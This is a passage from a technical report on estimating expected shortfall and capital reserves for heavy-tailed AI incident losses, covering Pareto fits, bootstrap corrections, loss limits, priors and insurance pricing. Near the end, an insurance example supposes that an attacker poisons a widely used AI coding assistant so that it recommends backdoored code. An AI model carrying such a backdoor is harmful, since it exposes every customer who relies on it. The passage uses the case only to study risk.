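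### Weighted averages of the largest losses

The empirical ES gives equal weight to every loss that lies fully within the worst share. Aichele and colleagues compared it with five alternatives, all from a catalog published by the European Banking Authority. All six estimators take a weighted average of the largest losses, and they differ mainly in the weight they give to the single largest loss.

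The argument for giving the largest loss extra weight is that it also has to represent losses nobody has seen yet. After n independent losses, the next one exceeds them all with probability 1/(n + 1). Four of the estimators therefore assign probability 1/(n + 1) to losses beyond the largest one on record. Two use a flat extension, which treats all of these losses as equal to the largest. The other two use a Pareto extension, in which they average 1/(1 − ξ) times the largest. Aichele and colleagues set ξ to 1/3, so the multiple is 1.5.

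| Estimator | Weight on the largest of 250 losses (p = 2.5%) | ES (10%) for the twenty invented losses |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 16.0% | $90,000 |
| Plain average, number of losses rounded down | 16.7% | $90,000 |
| Flat extension, tail rounded down | 23.1% | $96,000 |
| Flat extension, exact tail | 23.9% | $103,000 |
| Pareto extension, tail rounded down | 28.6% | $100,000 |
| Pareto extension, exact tail | 29.5% | $106,000 |

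In three of the original formulas, the weights add up to more than 100%. Aichele and colleagues scaled them down so that adding $1,000 to every loss adds exactly $1,000 to the estimate. With these weights, the estimate for two portfolios combined also never exceeds the sum of their separate estimates. This second property is useful to a bank, which can add two portfolios' results day by day. It matters less for two lists of AI incidents, which have no shared days.

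The scaling makes the estimate a weighted average, which can never exceed the largest recorded loss, and this is a drawback for short lists. Without the scaling, the exact Pareto extension gives $131,000 for the invented list, whose largest loss is $120,000.

Putting extra weight on the largest loss reduces the shortfall in the reserve but makes the estimate less stable. Aichele and colleagues simulated samples of 250 independent losses from a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 1/3 and estimated the ES at p = 2.5%. All figures are percentages of the true ES, and "typical error" means the root mean squared error.

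| Estimator | Mean bias | Median bias | Extra reserve needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | −2.0% | −9.2% | 14.1% | 37.2% |
| Flat extension, exact tail | +8.9% | −1.0% | 7.8% | 48.9% |
| Pareto extension, exact tail | +15.3% | +3.4% | 4.7% | 57.8% |

The exact Pareto extension is 15.3% too high on average but still leaves a company short by 4.7%. The empirical estimator has the smallest typical error but needs the largest top-up, so an analyst who chooses by typical error would pick the least safe estimator here. When the samples consisted of overlapping returns, all six estimators needed a top-up of 39% to 40%, so the choice hardly mattered.

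With only twenty losses and p = 5%, the scaled versions all reduce to the largest loss, or very nearly, while the unscaled Pareto extension multiplies that loss by almost 1.5. For the Pareto law with a = 1.5 and a smallest loss of $10,000, the true ES is $221,000, and the extension raises the average estimate from $198,500 to about $293,000. The median estimate rises only from $95,000 to $140,000, and the estimate is still too low for 71% of lists. Using the correct ξ of 2/3 would raise the median to $276,000 and the average to $576,000. A fixed multiple can't correct an estimate that depends on one loss, because it enlarges the overestimates along with the underestimates.

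### A generalized Pareto tail above a threshold

A fitted curve uses more than the largest loss to judge how heavy the tail is. The usual method sets a threshold u and models only the excess above it. For a wide class of distributions, the excess approaches a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises:

P(X − u > y, given that X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here ξ is the shape parameter, and β sets the scale of the excesses in dollars. If k of the n recorded losses exceed u, then for any p below k/n,

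VaR(p) = u + (β/ξ) × [(np/k)^(−ξ) − 1]

ES(p) = VaR(p) + [β + ξ × (VaR(p) − u)]/(1 − ξ).

The last term is the average excess over the VaR. It is finite only when ξ is below 1.

Seven of the twenty invented losses exceed $20,000. Maximum likelihood, which picks the curve that makes the recorded losses most probable, gives ξ = 0.44 and an ES at 10% of about $97,000. Other curves fit these seven losses almost as well. The last column shows the probability of the seven losses under each curve, relative to the best fit.

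| ξ | β | VaR (10%) | ES (10%) | Relative probability of the seven losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | $16,200 | $47,000 | $97,000 | 100% |
| 0.65 | $13,100 | $45,000 | $132,000 | 94% |
| 0.87 | $10,800 | $44,000 | $283,000 | 82% |
| 1.00 | $9,600 | $44,000 | Infinite | 73% |

The row with ξ = 0.65 is the ordinary Pareto law, which is the special case β = ξu. No statistical test could reject any of these curves with only seven losses. Their VaR values are nearly the same, but their ES ranges from $97,000 to infinity.

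Hoffmann and Börner (2019), in *Tail models and the statistical limit of accuracy in risk assessment*, give the large-sample variance of the fitted parameters, which implies a standard error for ξ of (1 + ξ)/√k, or 0.54 for the invented list. They warn that statistical errors grow enormously when the tail contains fewer than 50 losses. Analysts in finance and insurance usually treat the largest 10% to 15% of the data as the tail, so an analyst who does the same needs between 330 and 500 incidents of one kind to have 50 losses in the tail.

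A lower threshold includes more losses, but the theorem applies only to high thresholds. If small incidents follow a different pattern, for example because companies fix them with a routine refund, including them makes the estimate of ξ look more precise but moves it away from the tail's true value.

### The bootstrap correction

Pitera and Schmidt reduce the risk bias of a fitted estimate with a bootstrap. They simulate new lists from the fitted curve to see how much the estimate varies. For a generalized Pareto tail, the correction works as follows.

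1. Fit ξ and β to the recorded excesses.
2. Simulate a large number of new lists of the same length from the fitted curve (they used 50,000) and refit the curve to each.
3. Choose a trial multiplier m. For every simulated list, multiply its β by m and compute the ES, which becomes the reserve. Draw a new loss from the original fitted curve and subtract the reserve from it.
4. Compute the ES of these differences over all lists and losses together. Repeat with other multipliers until the result is as close to zero as possible.
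5. Multiply the original β by the chosen m and compute the final ES.

In the simulation, the analyst treats the original fitted curve as the true one, and can therefore see how far a reserve based on a list of this length tends to fall short. Changing β rescales the excess above the threshold without changing ξ.

Pitera and Schmidt tested the method on simulated tails of 50 losses each. They measured safety by the tail level covered, as in the overlapping-returns study, so a figure above the target means the reserve is too small. For ξ = 0.212, the target was the worst 5% of losses beyond the threshold, which is the worst 1% of all outcomes.

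| | Average ES, ξ = 0.212 | Tail level covered (target 5%) | Average ES, ξ = 0.388 | Tail level covered (target 7.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ES | 6.70 | 5.1% | 7.07 | 7.7% |
| Empirical | 6.14 | 10.0% | 6.80 | 13.6% |
| Fitted | 6.73 | 7.8% | 7.08 | 12.1% |
| Fitted and corrected | 7.66 | 5.7% | 8.03 | 9.2% |

The fitted estimate averages almost exactly the true value in both cases, but the tail level it covers is more than one and a half times the level it should cover, again because high and low reserves don't cancel out. For ξ = 0.212, the fitted reserves averaged 6.73, with a standard deviation of 2.01. A reserve of 6.73 would leave 0.042 uncovered per loss beyond the threshold, counting zero whenever the reserve is enough. If one company instead holds 4.72 and another holds 8.74, one standard deviation either side of the average, the first leaves 0.099 uncovered and the second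 0.021. The average is then 0.060, over 40% more than if both held 6.73.

The correction raises the average reserve by 14% and removes most of the problem. It relies on the estimated ξ, so a list that happens to look mild gets too small a correction. When Pitera and Schmidt calculated the multiplier from the true parameters instead, the reserve covered 5.0%, at an average cost of 7.88.

They also had to adapt the method to short, heavy-tailed samples. If the fitted VaR was among the highest 10% of all their estimates, they left it uncorrected, because raising an estimate that is already far too high wastes money. A company with one list can't copy this rule directly because it has no other estimates to compare with its own. Simulating lists from its own curve won't fill the gap, since the curve will look ordinary when compared with them.

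### Twenty Pareto losses with a fitted tail index

For the Pareto law with a known smallest loss, we can work out the errors of a fitted estimate exactly. The maximum likelihood estimate of ξ is the average of the logarithms of the losses, measured in units of the smallest loss. It is right on average. With twenty losses and a true ξ of 2/3, its standard error is 0.15. Putting it into the ES formula at p = 5% gives

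estimated ES = 20^ξ/(1 − ξ).

The median of this estimate is about $207,000, compared with $95,000 for the empirical estimator and a true value of $221,000. The estimate is too low for 53% of lists, down from 82%. Fitting the right family of curves removes nearly all of the median bias because every loss on the list helps determine ξ.

Individual estimates still vary widely. Half lie between $122,000 and $407,000, and one in twenty exceeds $2.3 million. In about 2% of lists, the estimated ξ is 1 or more, so the estimated ES is infinite, which makes the average over all lists infinite too. Excluding the infinite estimates wouldn't make the average finite, because lists with ξ just below 1 give arbitrarily large estimates.

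Pitera and Schmidt get finite averages partly because they estimate ξ and β from probability-weighted moments, which are averages of the losses weighted by rank. This method always returns a ξ below 1, even when the true value is higher. The estimated mean is therefore always finite, so a finite estimate is not evidence that the true mean is finite.

### Why some fitted models overstate capital

*Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness* (Opdyke, 2014) reports the opposite error, with estimates that are too high on average. Large US banks had to hold capital against operational losses, and most calculated it by fitting one distribution to the frequency of losses and another to their severity. The required capital was the annual total that losses would exceed once in a thousand years. In one of Opdyke's examples, the true figure was $391 million,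 but the estimates from 1,000 simulated datasets averaged $640 million, with a standard deviation of $834 million. Opdyke's employer, GE Capital, had an interest in lower requirements because regulators had designated it as systemically important, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

The bias is upward because an overestimate of ξ raises the result by more than an equal underestimate lowers it, an effect known as Jensen's inequality. In the example with twenty Pareto losses, the true ES is 22.1 units. An estimate of ξ one standard error too low gives an ES of 9.8 units, and one that is one standard error too high gives 62.5 units. These two results average about 36 units, even though the two estimates of ξ average to the true value.

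The bias is larger when there are fewer losses, a heavier tail, or a more extreme target, and operational-risk models combine all three. Fifteen losses a year for ten years give a record of about 150 losses. An annual total that occurs once in a thousand years then depends mainly on a single loss of a size that only one incident in 15,000 exceeds, which is a hundred times rarer than the record can show directly.

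| Severity distribution in Opdyke's simulations | Upward bias with about 150 losses | Upward bias with about 1,000 losses |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 6% to 18% | 1.5% to 4% |
| Lognormal, fitted above a reporting threshold | 19% to 91% | 3% to 9% |
| Generalized Pareto | 80% to 110% | 14% to 19% |

The larger figures for the lognormal with a reporting threshold matter for AI incidents because analysts fit the same kind of truncated curve when they correct for unreported small losses. This correction removes the bias caused by the missing losses but increases another bias.

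Hoffmann and Börner found the same upward bias by calculating the distribution of the estimated VaR at p = 0.1%. In their example with 100 tail losses, ξ = 0.25 and β = 1, the true VaR is 18.49 and the estimate averages 2.475 more, or 13% too much. For ξ between 0 and 0.5, they approximate the excess by

bias = 10^((7ξ + 3)/2)/k.

Doubling the number of tail losses halves the bias, while raising ξ by 0.1 more than doubles it. One suggested correction is to subtract the bias from the estimate. Opdyke also lowers the estimate, by scaling it according to the chosen distribution and the number of losses.

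### Adding to the estimate or subtracting from it

Pitera and Schmidt add to a fitted estimate, while Opdyke and, separately, Hoffmann and Börner subtract from one. Both corrections can be right for the same estimate, such as the fitted VaR for the twenty Pareto losses. At p = 5%, the true VaR is 7.37 units and the fitted one averages 8.20, which is 11% too high. Yet the next loss exceeds the fitted VaR 6.1% of the time instead of 5%, because a few lists with very high estimates raise the average without reducing how often losses exceed the estimates at other companies.

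Pitera and Schmidt quote an exact correction for this case. Instead of reading the fitted curve at p, the analyst reads it at

p* = exp(−n × [p^(−1/n) − 1]).

With twenty losses and p = 5%, p* is 3.9%. Using this p*, the next loss exceeds the estimate exactly 5% of the time, averaged over all possible lists. The corrected average is even further above the true VaR than the uncorrected average of 8.20.

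The same thing happens when we extrapolate as far beyond the data as Opdyke does. With 150 losses drawn from this distribution, the fitted estimate of the loss that 1 in 15,000 incidents exceeds is 15% too high on average, but the next loss still exceeds it a third more often than the intended 1 in 15,000.

The direction of the correction therefore depends on what the estimate is for. A bank that adds up capital over dozens of business units cares about the average error, because an upward bias in each unit carries over to the total, so it makes sense to adjust each estimate downward. A company or insurer that sets aside money based on a single estimate for one kind of incident is more concerned with running short, and should adjust the estimate upward. Applying both corrections would serve neither purpose, because they would partly cancel.

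Without correction, whether an estimate is too high or too low on average depends mostly on how far the formula extrapolates beyond the data. The empirical ES never extrapolates and is too low on average. Pitera and Schmidt's fitted ES covered the worst 5% of a tail with 50 losses, which is two or three losses, and was about right on average. Opdyke's target was far beyond the recorded losses, and the average estimate was much too high. A fitted ES can also be far too high at an ordinary p such as 5% if ξ is close to 1, because ES is more sensitive to ξ than VaR is.

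All of this assumes the analyst has fitted the right kind of curve. A lognormal fitted to losses with a Pareto tail can underestimate severity at every sample size, as can a single Pareto distribution fitted to a mixture of mild old incidents and severe recent ones. More data would make these estimates converge to the wrong value.

### Robust and small-sample estimators

Another approach assumes no particular tail shape and tries to avoid extreme estimates. Bartl and Eckstein compute the empirical ES for the whole record, then split the record into equal blocks and compute it for each block. They choose a lower and an upper limit between the 35th and 65th percentiles of the block estimates. If the estimate for the whole record lies outside these limits, they move it to the nearer one.

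Their simulation with 3,250 losses used blocks of 250 and limits at the 50th and 60th percentiles. Errors larger than one unit fell from 13,637 to 1,568 in a million samples, and no estimate was off by more than 45%. The method also tolerates a small share of false entries, which would help if a database contained a few wildly exaggerated losses.

Bartl and Eckstein's block method doesn't help with short lists. For a Pareto law, its guarantee requires a tail index above 2. With the constants in their proof, it also requires more than 50,000 losses at p = 10%, although they expect that better constants are possible. On a list of twenty losses at p = 5%, the ES for the whole list is the largest loss, which is also the highest of the block estimates. The method's upper limit is meant to remove freak overestimates, but here it will almost always lower the ES and mostly remove the effect of the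 one loss that shows how bad incidents can get. With blocks of five from the Pareto law with a = 1.5, a typical block estimate is only $39,000, compared with the true ES of $221,000.

Pan, Pang and Zhao (2018), in *A Simple and Robust Approach for Expected Shortfall Estimation*, propose a method for small samples. They fit a normal distribution to the tail alone. To estimate the ES at p = 1%, they match the distribution to the loss that 5% of losses exceed and to the average squared excess above that loss. They then adjust the result with a factor, derived from Student's t distributions, that depends on how skewed the tail is.

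Even without the adjustment, fitting the normal distribution only to the tail greatly reduces the error. When losses follow a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 0.3, a normal distribution fitted to all the losses underestimates the ES at p = 1% by 52%, while one fitted to the tail overestimates it by 8%. These errors are calculated from known distributions, so they exclude the error from having few recorded losses. In simulated small samples, Pan and colleagues report smaller mean squared errors for this approach than for the empirical average or a generalized Pareto fit.

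A small mean squared error doesn't ensure a sufficient reserve, as the comparison of the six weighted averages showed. The method also relies on the average squared excess, which is infinite in the true distribution when the tail index is 2 or less. Pan and colleagues note that any actual sample still gives a finite figure, and they include some such distributions in their tests. With twenty losses, however, the top 5% is a single loss. Lowering the starting point to the top 20% of the invented list, without the skewness adjustment, gives an ES at p = 10% of about $90,000, the same as the empirical estimate. Fitting a normal curve to the four losses in that tail adds no information about larger ones.

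### Estimates from ten, fifty and 250 losses

The Pareto example gives an upper limit on the precision an analyst can expect, because in it every loss follows the same Pareto distribution and only the tail index is uncertain. The true ES in the example is $221,000 at p = 5%.

| Losses on the list | Median estimate | Range containing the middle 90% of estimates | Infinite estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
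| 10 | $194,000 | $46,000 to infinity | 7% |
| 20 | $207,000 | $67,000 to $2.3 million | 2% |
| 50 | $215,000 | $99,000 to $700,000 | 0.1% |
| 250 | $220,000 | $150,000 to $347,000 | Practically none |

With about ten losses, an analyst can't defend a single figure for the ES at 5%. The empirical estimate is the largest loss, which is below the true ES on 91% of such lists. The analyst can defend a conditional estimate instead. If the VaR at 20% is about $27,000 and the tail follows a Pareto law from there, the ES at 20% is $54,000 for ξ = 1/2, $81,000 for ξ = 2/3 and $162,000 for ξ = 5/6. The analyst can estimate the VaR from the list but needs another source for ξ.

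Fifty losses can support an order-of-magnitude estimate. If the analyst treats the top 10% to 15% as the tail, a generalized Pareto fit would use only five to eight losses, so a one-parameter Pareto law with a lower threshold is more realistic. The analyst should report its result alongside the empirical ES, with a range for each, and set p to 10% or 20% rather than 1%. If the figure will serve as a reserve, the bootstrap correction is worth making, because the uncertainty it allows for is large with so few losses.

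With 250 losses, the ES at 5% depends on twelve or thirteen incidents, and an analyst can report an estimate and range that most readers would find useful. The ES at 1% would still depend on only two or three. The range in the table is too narrow if the Pareto law holds only in the tail. In that case, only the top 10% to 15% of losses, or 25 to 38 incidents, can be used to estimate ξ. If the true ξ is 2/3, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.3, compared with 0.04 when all 250 losses follow the law. An estimate one standard error too high would put ξ close to 1, where the ES becomes infinite.

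These are counts of independent losses. If 250 incidents came from 50 separate flaws, and incidents from the same flaw caused nearly equal losses, the row for 50 would be the better guide.

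## Using limits and outside information when the records are too few

A fitted curve can give an infinite ES, as it did for about 7% of the ten-loss lists in the previous section. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) points out that an infinite ES is hard to interpret as a capital reserve.

If none of twenty independent incidents cost more than $1 million, the true share of incidents above $1 million could still be as high as 14%. At that share, about 5% of twenty-incident lists would contain no loss above $1 million. Such a list also gives no direct evidence of how large those losses would be. *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) concludes that, for Pareto models, analysts with N observations can't generally claim to estimate expected shortfall at tail probabilities below some constant divided by N.

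In both cases the analyst has to add information from outside the list. The simplest addition is an upper limit on the loss.

### How an upper limit changes the estimate

Suppose losses follow a Pareto law but can't exceed h times the smallest loss. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, gives the mean of this truncated law. With the smallest loss as the unit, it is

mean = a/(1 − a) × (h^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − h^(−a)).

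For a = 0.8 and a limit of 10,000, the mean is 4 × 5.31/0.9994, or about 21. Raising the limit to 1,000,000 raises the mean to about 59, and removing it makes the mean infinite. If the smallest loss is $10,000, the two limits are $100 million and $10 billion.

The ES depends even more on the limit. If v is the VaR of the truncated law,

ES(p) = a/(1 − a) × (h^(1−a) − v^(1−a))/(p × (1 − h^(−a))).

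At p = 5% and with a smallest loss of $10,000, this gives the following values.

| Tail index a | ES, limit of $100 million | ES, limit of $10 billion | ES, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $215,000 | $220,000 | $221,000 |
| 1.1 | $800,000 | $1.1 million | $1.7 million |
| 0.8 | $3.4 million | $11 million | Infinite |

At a = 1.5, the limit has little effect on the ES. At a = 1.1, the ES is finite without a limit, but a limit of $100 million cuts it by more than half. At a = 0.8, the higher limit more than triples the ES but raises the VaR only from $417,000 to $423,000.

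An analyst can't tell from a short list of losses which limit is right. With a = 0.8 and no limit, only about one loss in 1,600 would exceed $100 million, so a list of twenty would have a 1.3% chance of containing one. The analyst therefore has to defend the limit with other evidence, and should show the result for more than one limit.

### Where a limit comes from

Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, list several natural limits on losses. A firm can't lose more than its capitalization, a loan can't lose more than its value, and a war can't kill more than the world's population. They warn that a reinsurer, which insures other insurers, may hold many capped contracts on the same source of risk, so its total loss can far exceed the cap on any one contract.

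For AI incidents, the limit depends on whose loss the analyst is measuring. A developer with $100 million in assets can't pay out more than that, which limits the loss to its owners. But a faulty product could cost its customers much more, so the developer's assets don't limit the severity of the incident.

Data can occasionally reveal an upper limit on losses. In *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, Albrecher and Beirlant (2025) examine annual flood losses in Germany from 1980 to 2013 as a percentage of the value of the building stock. The losses follow a Pareto law up to a point, but the fifteen largest are smaller than the law predicts. From this departure, they estimate a maximum annual loss of 0.28% of the building stock's value. The method needs many losses near the limit, and few kinds of AI incident are likely to provide them.

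The mean also depends on the form of the limit. Truncation assumes that losses above the limit never happen and spreads their probability over smaller ones. Under a policy limit, larger losses still happen, and the insurer pays the limit for each. Taleb and Cirillo prefer a third form, a transformation that compresses large losses so that they approach the limit without reaching it. For a = 0.8, the three forms give these means, in units of the smallest loss.

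| Form of the limit | Limit of 10,000 | Limit of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 21 | 59 |
| Transformation | 25 | 69 |
| Cap | 28 | 75 |

Here the choice of form changes the mean by about a third at most, while the choice of limit nearly triples it. The tail may also decline gradually. Albrecher and Beirlant note that insurers may inspect the largest claims more closely, which can make the extreme tail lighter than one would expect from medium-sized claims.

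### The shadow mean

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) applied a method based on this transformation to deaths in war. They collected data on 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. To make the conflicts comparable, they multiplied each death toll by the ratio of the 2015 world population to the world population at the time. The method then has four steps.

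1. Choose a lower limit L and an upper limit H. They set H at 7.2 billion, the world population in 2015.
2. Replace each death toll y with z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L)). Small tolls hardly change, so 72 million becomes about 72.4 million. A toll of 3.6 billion becomes about 5 billion, and H itself becomes infinite.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto tail to the transformed tolls, which no longer have an upper limit.
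4. Convert the fitted curve back to the original scale and calculate its average, which must now be finite.

The result is called the shadow mean because it isn't visible in the data. The fitted shape parameter ξ was about 1.5 for the original death tolls and 1.59 for the adjusted ones, so without a limit the mean would be infinite. The table compares the shadow mean with the ordinary average of the conflicts above each threshold. That average is an empirical ES, with p equal to the share of conflicts above the threshold.

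| Threshold (adjusted deaths) | Sample mean | Shadow mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 12.8 million | 36.8 million | 2.88 |
| 145,000 | 17.7 million | 36.9 million | 2.08 |
| 500,000 | 28.8 million | 56.5 million | 1.96 |
| 1 million | 39.5 million | 65.5 million | 1.85 |

For the unadjusted death tolls, the ratio was between 1.6 and 7.5. These ratios are less exact than they look, since the published formula and parameters for the 145,000 threshold give a shadow mean of about 30.5 million, which would lower the ratio from 2.08 to about 1.7.

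Cirillo and Taleb report that raising the upper limit H from 7.2 billion to 9 billion raises the shadow mean by only 9%. But their limit is world population, which is unusually well known. With the same ξ, a limit ten times as high would more than double the shadow mean, and for many AI incidents, estimates of the largest possible loss could easily differ tenfold.

The method also needs a long record to estimate ξ. Cirillo and Taleb had 331 conflicts above their threshold for unadjusted deaths, which gave a standard error of 0.12. With twenty losses in the tail and the same ξ, the standard error would be about 0.56.

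### Objections to the method

Corral argues that the transformation is arbitrary, because many others also leave ordinary losses almost unchanged and keep losses within the same limit, but give a different mean. He tested this on the version that Cirillo and Taleb applied to 72 epidemics in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020). He kept their tail index of 0.62, set the limit at 8 billion deaths, and calculated the mean death toll of epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths.

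| Assumption about the largest epidemics | Average deaths |
|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb's transformation | 26.5 million |
| Three variants of that transformation | 3.9 million to 20.7 million |
| Truncation at 8 billion | 18.3 million |
| Cap at 8 billion | 29.9 million |
| Sample mean | 14.0 million |

Two of the three variants give a mean below the sample mean, so whether the correction raises or lowers the estimate depends on which variant is assumed. Corral also shows that the original transformation concentrates probability just below the limit, as if epidemics that kill nearly everyone were especially likely, which is why its mean is higher than the truncated one. The truncated mean is lower both in Corral's figures and in the results for a = 0.8 above, although Taleb and Cirillo had expected it to be higher, particularly when a is below 1.

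His main objection applies to every version. The models differ noticeably only above about a billion deaths, and a record of 72 epidemics has roughly a 1% chance of including one that large. He concludes that calculating such means is pointless and that analysts should use other measures of risk. That conclusion seems too strong for anyone who has to choose a reserve, but the objection is a good reason to report results under several assumptions side by side.

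Spagat (2017), in *Pinker versus Taleb*, criticizes the war study for different reasons. Cirillo and Taleb had refused to share their data, so others couldn't check it. He also objects that their extrapolation treats two thousand years of war as the product of one unchanging process, and that they never tested whether the period after 1945 was different. Cirillo and Taleb had partly addressed this in the original paper, where they write that they don't assume a single cause of conflict, and where using only conflicts since 1500 lowers ξ from 1.50 to 1.41. But that check doesn't isolate the years after 1945, and AI systems change much faster than the conditions of war did over most of those two thousand years.

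### Lookalike distributions

An analyst can also borrow a distribution from losses similar to the ones being estimated. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes this for AI systems without a failure history. It matches on the task, so the analyst starts with the record of people or conventional machines doing the same job.

He describes two versions. In the first, the analyst assumes that the AI system follows the older system's distribution with probability 1 − ε and, with a small probability ε, fails in a way that follows a heavy-tailed distribution. In the second, the analyst starts with the older system's distribution, re-estimates its parameters as AI data arrive, and changes to a heavier-tailed family if the old one stops fitting.

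Perrier's example is an invented logistics company with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. Picking takes 10 time units on average without AI. With AI it usually takes 8, but there is a 2% chance of a delay drawn from a Pareto distribution. He simulated the chain using two ways of linking the stages. One correlated the sizes of their outcomes, and the other moved each stage between working, minor failure and major failure. Both combined cost and time into a single loss figure.

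| | Mean | VaR (5%) | ES (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated outcomes, no AI | 13.0 | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| Correlated outcomes, AI at all stages | 11.8 | 30.6 | 63.1 |
| Failure states, no AI | 39.6 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| Failure states, AI at all stages | 43.9 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

In the first model, AI lowers the VaR by 29% but raises the ES by 25%. In the second, it raises both. Perrier assumed that AI would add rare, severe failures, so the increase in ES is not evidence about AI. He also gives the AI forecaster a 2% chance of an error that he intended to be extreme, but these errors average 3.7, while its ordinary errors have an average size of 8.

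The method's main weakness is that the older system's record contains no information about ε or the size of the new extreme failures, so the analyst has to guess both. If every extreme failure costs more than the VaR, these failures contribute ε/p times their average cost to the ES. With ε = 2%, p = 5% and an average cost of $1 million, they contribute $400,000. Doubling either guess doubles this contribution, however well the analyst has matched the ordinary failures.

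### A prior for the tail index

In a Bayesian estimate, the analyst uses the borrowed record more cautiously, taking only the tail index from it and revising that value with the AI incidents. Albrecher and Beirlant report that insurers routinely combine scarce claims data with data on related risks and expert opinion.

For a Pareto law with a known smallest loss, the calculation is simple. If the analyst describes the initial uncertainty about a with a gamma distribution, this prior has the same effect as adding m imaginary losses to the list. The combined estimate is

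ξ = (m × prior ξ + n × list ξ)/(m + n),

where n is the number of recorded losses and "list ξ" is the maximum likelihood estimate from those losses alone. The number m sets how much the analyst trusts the borrowed record.

Cyber losses or banks' operational losses would be natural sources for a prior, but public records of them can have the selection problems described earlier. Albrecher and Beirlant cite large marine liability claims with ξ between 0.8 and 1.1. If we center the prior at 0.95 and treat that range as one standard error on either side, the prior has the weight of about 40 losses. Suppose ten AI incidents have a list ξ of 0.67, which alone gives an ES at 5% of $221,000. The table shows how far these ten incidents move this prior and a milder one.

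| Prior ξ | Weight m | ES from the prior alone | ξ after ten incidents | ES after ten incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | $3.4 million | 0.89 | $1.4 million |
| 0.95 | 10 | $3.4 million | 0.81 | $590,000 |
| 0.50 | 40 | $89,000 | 0.53 | $106,000 |
| 0.50 | 10 | $89,000 | 0.58 | $138,000 |

The same ten incidents give an ES of $106,000 or $1.4 million, depending on the prior. If the prior has a weight of 40, ten incidents move ξ only a fifth of the way from the prior value to the value estimated from the incidents alone, and it would take forty to move it halfway. The weight of 40 reflects only the precision of the marine estimate, and marine accidents have little in common with software faults, so a weight of 10 or less is easier to defend.

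An analyst who uses a prior still needs an upper limit on the loss. In the first row, there is still a 23% chance that ξ is 1 or more. Without a limit, the ES is infinite for those values, and so is its average over all plausible values of ξ.

### Scenarios and forecasts

When no severe incident has occurred, analysts often describe a hypothetical one and estimate what it would cost. Suppose the ES at 5% is $221,000 for a coding tool's ordinary failures. An engineer describes a faulty update that deletes data at a thousand companies and costs $50 million in total. If one incident in 1,000 were like this, it would add about 0.001 × $50 million/0.05, or $1 million, to the ES. If it were one in 10,000, it would add about $100,000. In either case, a list of twenty incidents would almost certainly contain no such update, so analysts can't use the list to tell which probability is right.

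Scenarios are more useful for estimating the size of a loss than its probability. Engineers can count the customers who receive an update and estimate the cost of restoring their data, but they have much less evidence about how often such an incident will happen. A set of scenarios also leaves out any incident its writers failed to imagine.

An analyst can work out a tail index from the probabilities that forecasting sites give for two sizes of loss. Metaculus once showed an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, and a 25% chance of at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. If such events occur independently at a steady rate, the expected numbers of events are 1.61 and 0.29, a ratio of 5.6. The implied tail index is 0.75 if the forecasts are treated as forecasts of deaths and 0.32 if they are treated as forecasts of dollars. Neither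 value is exact, because either kind of harm would count, but both are below 1, so the average loss is not finite unless losses have an upper limit.

Forecasts on lightly used markets may be inconsistent. On Manifold, where users bet play money, the chance of an AI disaster killing at least 1,000 people before 2029 once stood at 55%, while the chance of at least 10,000 deaths stood at 56%, even though the second can't be more likely than the first. Forecasts on these markets also give the chance that an event will happen anywhere by a certain date. Turning that chance into a severity estimate requires the expected number of incidents of the same kind over the same period.

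In a statement about pandemic forecasts, Taleb (2020) argues that forecasting a single value for a heavy-tailed quantity violates both common sense and probability theory. Asking forecasters for the probability that the loss exceeds each of several amounts avoids part of this objection, because the answers describe a distribution.

### A ceiling without an expected value

The reinsurer Gen Re argued in August 2026 that for some AI losses, insurers can state a maximum but no expected value. Its argument uses the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they aren't. A poisoned AI model that many companies depend on is a case of uncertainty, because no such event has happened at scale and insurers have no frequency to observe. An insurer's model will still produce an expected value, but it will be based on an assumed distribution.

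Gen Re describes a hypothetical insurer with 10,000 cyber policies, each with an annual premium of $15,000 and a limit of $2 million. About 2% of customers have an ordinary incident each year, at an average cost of $250,000. The expected annual loss is $50 million against $150 million in premiums, and the insurer can estimate it from its own claims. Suppose 4,000 customers use the same AI coding assistant, and an attacker poisons its underlying model so that it recommends code with a hidden backdoor. The insurer could then pay up to 4,000 × $2 million, or $8 billion, which is 53 years of premiums.

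Gen Re recommends using the contract to limit losses from a shared software source. A lower limit of $100,000 per policy for these losses would reduce the maximum loss to $400 million, or 267% of annual premiums, whatever the probability of the attack. If the insurer doesn't know which customers share a supplier, it can assume that all 10,000 do, which gives a maximum of $1 billion.

The arithmetic is sound, but Gen Re has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since a reinsurer pays less when the policies it reinsures have lower limits. The lower limit also leaves the total loss from the attack unchanged. Customers bear up to $7.6 billion more of it, and they still need to know how much to set aside.

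It is still reasonable to estimate a number. Albrecher and Beirlant note that reinsurers sometimes have to price risks without a single data point. Any price for this cover implies a judgment about probability. If the insurer kept the $2 million limits and charged 10% more, it would collect an extra $15 million a year. Assuming every affected policy paid its full limit, that would cover the expected cost of the attack only if its annual probability were below 0.19%, or about one in 530. If the average payment were a quarter of the limit, the break-even probability would be 0.75%. An insurer that thinks the true probability is above the break-even figure should refuse to sell at that price, and it doesn't need to know the exact probability to decide.

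Gen Re is right that such a number shouldn't look like an estimate from claims data. Publishing the ceiling with a range of break-even probabilities would avoid that and give customers more information than the ceiling alone.

### How insurers cap and exclude these losses

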